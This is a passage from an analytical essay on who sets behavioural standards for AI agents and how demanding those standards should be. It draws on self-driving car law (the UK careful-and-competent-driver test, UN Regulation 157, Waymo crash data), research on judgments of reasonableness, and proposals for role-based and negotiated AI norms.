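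An agent can also hold people to rules they endorse on reflection. The owner could tell the pantry to buy only small bags, and a user could tell her agent never to give health data to advertisers. If the agent then declines a tempting discount offered in exchange for her medical history, it is following her own standard. This is the most direct answer to the charge of paternalism, because the user decides what counts as a mistake.

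A person who sets rules for her agent may later change her mind. A rule she can cancel in one click won't help in a moment of temptation, but one she can't cancel holds her to a past decision after she has changed her mind. She could choose a delay when she sets the rule, so that cancelling it takes effect the next day. The rule may also be unrealistic. Someone who has just read about a data breach may ask for more privacy than she will want in a week, so the agent should tell her what the rule has cost her, such as the discounts the agent has declined, and let her reconsider.

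The user's endorsement is enough only when the consequences fall mainly on the user. If she wants her agent to upload her contact list in exchange for a free app, the agent would disclose the phone numbers of people who have not agreed to her rules.

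## Who sets the norm, and how demanding should it be?

People in a user's contact list have a stake in what her agent does with their phone numbers, just as pedestrians have a stake in how a driverless car behaves. A passenger in a hurry can't decide for pedestrians how much risk the car should take. Lawmakers have therefore had to choose a standard that protects everyone on the road, and they based it on human drivers, though not typical ones.

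### The careful and competent driver

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can safely drive itself. The principles must aim to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that Britain's roads are safer than they would be without these vehicles.

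A self-driving fleet that was slightly safer than the average drivers it replaced would make the roads safer, but it would still fall short of a careful driver. A fleet as safe as a careful driver could cause more crashes if it mostly carried people who would otherwise have taken the train, because it would add traffic.

In June 2026 the British government published a draft of the statement in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation describes a careful and competent driver as safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. Under the draft, any human data used for comparison should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, so a normative standard determines which drivers are included.

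The law commissions that advised on the Act also considered two other standards, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault and a vehicle that is safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded to them agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. When an earlier government proposed the careful and competent driver as the standard, 56 percent of respondents supported it and 39 percent opposed it.

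The current government decided against a higher standard partly because nobody has defined one that regulators could measure. This is a weak reason, because its own call for evidence produced no clear definition of "careful and competent" either. A better argument is that delay would lead to more injuries. Suppose human drivers cause 100 serious injuries a year on the trips that driverless cars could take over. Allowing a car that halves this number would prevent 50 injuries a year, so waiting four years for a better car would mean 200 more injuries. But a strict standard may also push manufacturers to build the better car.

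The government also rejected a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions, because British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets it. The draft instead lists ten principles, most of which describe behavior, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific human standard, that of a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

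Judging people by their behavior works well because someone who passes a driving test can also recognize a child in a costume. A machine might keep its distance and signal correctly but fail to recognize the child. Good behavior in a test is therefore weaker evidence about a machine than about a person, and regulators will still need to count crashes.

### A careful driver as a formula

Engineers need a more exact standard than the phrase "competent and careful" driver. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane, contains two computer models of such a driver. UNECE, the UN commission responsible for the regulation, offers them as guidance on which crashes a competent and careful driver could prevent.

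In the first model, the driver notices another car cutting in when its center is more than 0.375 meters from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then reaches full braking force 0.6 seconds later. Suppose the other car is 10 meters per second slower. To avoid a crash, the driver needs a gap of about

10 × (0.4 + 0.75) + 9.5 = 21 meters.

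The driver closes the first part of the distance before braking and the remaining 9.5 meters while braking. If the gap is only 15 meters, the modeled driver can't prevent the crash, but a machine that starts braking within half a second can. The regulation acknowledges that automated systems may avoid some crashes that people can't. A threshold based on human reaction times may therefore excuse a machine for a crash it could have prevented.

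The second model anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to the risk. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on reconstructions of 38 near-crashes recorded in the cars of American volunteers, who had each braked in time when another car cut in. In each test, the model's braking replaced the volunteer's. The first model generally braked later than the volunteers and crashed three times. The second braked much earlier than they did, possibly because it overreacted to small sideways movements.

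The choice of near-crashes explains little of the difference. It makes the volunteers look better, since all of them avoided a crash, but only three of the 685 events the researchers sampled from were crashes. The researchers excluded distracted drivers but did not select the volunteers for skill. A car could therefore match the first model and still handle such situations worse than ordinary attentive drivers.

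In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulation for fully driverless systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), these systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The regulation is not yet final, because countries have six months to object to the draft that the United Nations (2026) circulated after July 28. Proposed guidance, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they define the competent and careful driver, without presuming that any one approach is better. Manufacturers would therefore write the definition, though regulators could question a lenient one.

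### Which human is the baseline?

The robotaxi company Waymo publishes comparisons with average drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports these crash rates per million miles, regardless of who was at fault:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Average human driver | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
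| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The human rates come from police records for the same cities, excluding freeways, and are weighted toward the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74 percent. The figures imply that Waymo had about 3 serious crashes, while average drivers would have had 58 over the same distance. The difference is far too large to be chance, but 3 crashes are too few to estimate Waymo's rate precisely. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance.

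Even the choice of city affects how AI compares with human drivers. Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but only 65 percent fewer in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rates in the two cities were similar (0.67 and 0.86), but the human rate was 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

These figures show that Waymo's cars are much safer than average drivers on these roads, but they don't directly show whether the cars are as safe as careful ones. If h is the average driver's crash rate, f is the careful driver's rate as a share of that average, and w is Waymo's rate, then Waymo's reduction compared with a careful driver is

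1 − w / (f × h).

Police records don't provide a crash rate for careful drivers, so the shares in this table are hypothetical:

| Careful driver's injury-crash rate, as a share of the average | Crashes per million miles | Waymo compared with a careful driver |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| 50% | 1.89 | 64% fewer |
| 25% | 0.94 | 29% fewer |
| 18% | 0.68 | About the same |
| 10% | 0.38 | 78% more |

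Careful drivers would be safer than Waymo's cars only if they had less than about 18 percent of the average number of injury crashes. That seems unlikely, because careful drivers can't prevent every crash that others cause. For example, someone who stops properly at a red light can still be hit from behind.

Waymo has also compared its system with a model of a better driver. In 2022 its researchers introduced NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". This imaginary driver is never drunk, drowsy or distracted, and is always looking at the danger when it develops. No real person drives like this all the time. The researchers simulated how NIEON and Waymo's system would have responded in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona:

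| Driver | Crashes avoided | Reduction in the risk of serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| NIEON | 62.5% | 84% |
| Waymo's system | 75% | 93% |

Waymo's system crashed in 25 percent of the simulations and NIEON in 37.5 percent, so the system had a third fewer crashes than the attentive driver. Its advantage over average drivers was much larger, at 82 percent. The two figures come from different kinds of crash, so the difference between them is only a rough guide to how much the baseline matters. The simulations also covered few crashes, and Waymo designed both the system and the model it was measured against.

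Attention alone was enough to avoid most of these fatal crashes. A system could therefore beat the average driver largely because it is never drunk or distracted, even if it handled sudden danger worse than an attentive person would. Comparing the system with NIEON would reveal that weakness.

### What do people consider reasonable?

Courts faced the same choice long before driverless cars. In negligence law, people are at fault if they take less care than a "reasonable person" would. Legal scholars have long debated whether this person does what is common or what is good.

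In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018), the legal scholar Kevin Tobia asked ordinary people to estimate average, ideal or reasonable quantities in various legal situations. For the delay before a criminal trial, their mean answers were 17 weeks for the average, 7 for the ideal and 10 for a reasonable delay. The reasonable figure also fell between the ideal and the average for other quantities, such as lawyers' fees and loan interest rates. The average and the ideal together predicted what people considered reasonable better than either did alone.

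We can express the trial result as

reasonable = ideal + s × (average − ideal),

where s is the weight people give to the average. Here s is 0.3, because 10 = 7 + 0.3 × (17 − 7). If this weight stayed the same and people came to believe that the average delay was 27 weeks, they would consider 13 weeks reasonable. Common bad practice would make the standard more lenient.

The same could happen with AI. If people get used to chatbots that invent facts, they may start to consider some invention reasonable. In driving, expectations could rise instead. People may expect more of every driver as driverless cars make driving safer on average, while a rule tied to a competent human driver would stay the same. Regulators may eventually need to compare a new driverless car with the best existing ones.

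Tobia's results describe how people judge, so they can't settle how courts or regulators should judge. But they suggest that a standard between the average and the ideal will make sense to the public. In workshops for the British government, participants were more accepting of the "careful and competent driver" standard once they understood that such a driver was better than average.

### A standard for each role

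Regulators of self-driving cars could build on driving tests and traffic law, but AI assistants have no comparable tradition. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that, instead of being trained to satisfy preferences, each AI system should meet normative standards suited to its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

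They first argue that preferences are a poor summary of what people value. People build their preferences from reasons, and some of their values may have no common scale. A parent may be unable to say how much money an evening with their children is worth, but a utility function has to put both on one scale.

Expected utility theory doesn't fill this gap, because an agent with consistent preferences could still pursue cruel goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable, and that an agent can be rational without ranking everything on one scale.

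So, they argue, even an assistant with one user needs a better target than that user's preferences, which change over time and differ between settings. Learning from preferences can still work for a narrow task in which people are willing to trade one value against another. But a general assistant should aim to do what a good assistant would do.

A developer with many users also has to combine conflicting preferences. People may misreport their preferences to influence the result, and adding up their answers mixes what they want for themselves with what they think a norm requires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want people to agree on standards for many different AI systems, instead of building one system that serves humanity's combined preferences.

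Suppose a student asks for the answer to a homework problem an hour before it is due. The student would prefer the answer, and a search engine should provide it, but a good tutor would help the student work it out. A developer who asks raters "Which reply do you prefer?" may get a different benchmark from one who asks "Which reply would a good tutor give?"

The argument is more convincing about the limits of preferences than about roles. What a good assistant should do depends heavily on what its user wants, so a standard based on the assistant's role must still account for preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their paper covers too much ground to argue decisively for any one claim, and they present it as a research agenda.

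### Can a good norm survive a bad incentive?

An AI system can also follow its instructions perfectly while the company that runs it pursues a harmful goal. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) extends the proposal to the institutions around AI. In one of its examples, a user of a social network wants meaningful connection. The platform measures this as daily active users, advertisers as ad views, and investors as quarterly revenue, so none of them measures connection itself.

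They propose "thick models of value", which would record what people care about and why. A thick model should distinguish two hours of talking with friends from two hours of compulsive scrolling, which a record of clicks can't do. It should also help people discuss their disagreements. A ranking shows only that one group puts free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, while a thick model would include reasons they can debate, such as the search for truth or the protection of human dignity.

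Edelman and colleagues don't think it is enough to write values down in ordinary language, as developers often do in prompts and lists of principles. For example, an AI moderator with a rule against slurs may ban members of a minority who have reclaimed a slur. Developers have to keep adding corrections as vague principles fail in new situations. However, Edelman and colleagues concede that the alternative, thick models, is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

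They criticize attempts to "clean" preferences of error and addiction for relying on outside norms, but their own proposal has the same problem, because a thick model also has to separate real values from fads and addictions. They suggest including what "most people would recognize as legitimate values", a descriptive standard that could exclude an unusual but sincere commitment. They compare the model to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without choosing what anyone says. Still, someone whose religious practice the model classified as a mere taste would not find it neutral.

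### Who gets to negotiate?

Under the British law, the transport secretary sets the standard for driverless cars in a statement. The secretary must consult groups that represent the industry, road users and the cause of road safety, and both houses of Parliament must approve the first statement. The secretary chooses which groups to consult, but voters can remove the government, and people who will never ride in a driverless car are still represented in Parliament.

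AI assistants usually have no comparable process. In Constitutional AI, a training method used by one major developer, a model judges answers against a short list of written principles. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, point out that the public generally does not help write these lists. The one more participatory version they found included only Americans.

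Including everyone affected in the process would create new difficulties. An AI system that screens job applications affects the employer, the applicants and people who might have applied. If everyone has to agree, any group can block a standard it dislikes. If a majority is enough, minorities can lose, as they do when developers add up preferences. An employer who can buy another system also has more bargaining power than an applicant who needs the job.

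Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's results suggest that agreement would be hard to reach. They analyzed an earlier survey in which 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, and most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter of respondents.

Many of the 51 percent who didn't mention truthfulness may still want truthful answers, since the responses averaged 40 words and people probably wrote down whatever came to mind first. The respondents were English-speaking online workers. Two researchers who independently coded a sample of the responses reached only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

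The answers in which people asked for opposite things are better evidence of disagreement. Some people wanted a model to behave like a human, while others specifically did not. Some wanted guardrails, which others objected to as censorship or political correctness. People who asked for truthfulness also meant different things by it, with some wanting sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. A model can't always satisfy all three, since experts may reject the unpopular view.

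Some of these conflicts can be resolved in practice by separating what a model should do by default from what it should do on request, a distinction many respondents made. For example, a model could use a neutral tone until a user asks for a friendlier one. This supports fitting norms to the situation. The approach works less well for guardrails, because a user who can switch them off may harm someone else.

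### When norms conflict

People who agree on a list of norms still have to decide which takes priority when two conflict. The British draft calls for vehicles to obey traffic law and interact safely with emergency services, but it doesn't rank its ten principles. A car that can make room for an ambulance only by crossing a lane marking has to break one of these norms or get permission to do so.

Regulation 157 permits a car to cross lane markings to make way for emergency vehicles if national traffic rules or the "common practise" of other road users requires it. This legal norm uses a descriptive standard to settle the conflict between staying in lane and making way. That is sensible because making way only works if drivers do it in the same way. But common practice would be a bad basis for a speed limit on a road where most people speed.

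Conflicts are harder to resolve when a system has two roles. A store's shopping assistant may have to choose between recommending the product that suits the customer and the one that earns the store more. Good salespeople and good advisers follow different norms, and the store decides which role the assistant has. Even if people negotiated an excellent standard for advisers, the store could avoid it by calling its assistant a salesperson.

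Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe one proposal for ranking norms, "personalisation within bounds". Users could adapt a model to their own tastes as long as it didn't violate the community's rules. This protects other people and leaves private matters to the user, who may have good reason to resent a designer's corrections. But someone still has to set the bounds, and guardrails were among the things respondents disagreed about most.

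### Whose values are they?

Companies could also present their own values as a shared norm. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite the researcher Kush Varshney's argument that developers pass off their particular values as universal and impose them on users around the world. Many AI companies aim for models that are "helpful, honest, and harmless". Few people would object to those words, but the words are so broad that each company decides how to apply them, such as whether a frank answer about drugs is helpful or harmful.

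The same risk exists in driving, where a manufacturer could choose a definition of a careful driver that its cars already meet. But the UN's driver models are public, down to the tenth of a second, so Olleja and colleagues could show that they didn't match real drivers. A developer could open its norm for a "good assistant" to similar criticism by publishing specific cases, the answers it counts as correct and its reasons. People in different countries could then judge the same cases without seeing the developer's answers. Their disagreement would show where a supposedly shared norm is the developer's own choice, though it wouldn't prove the developer wrong.
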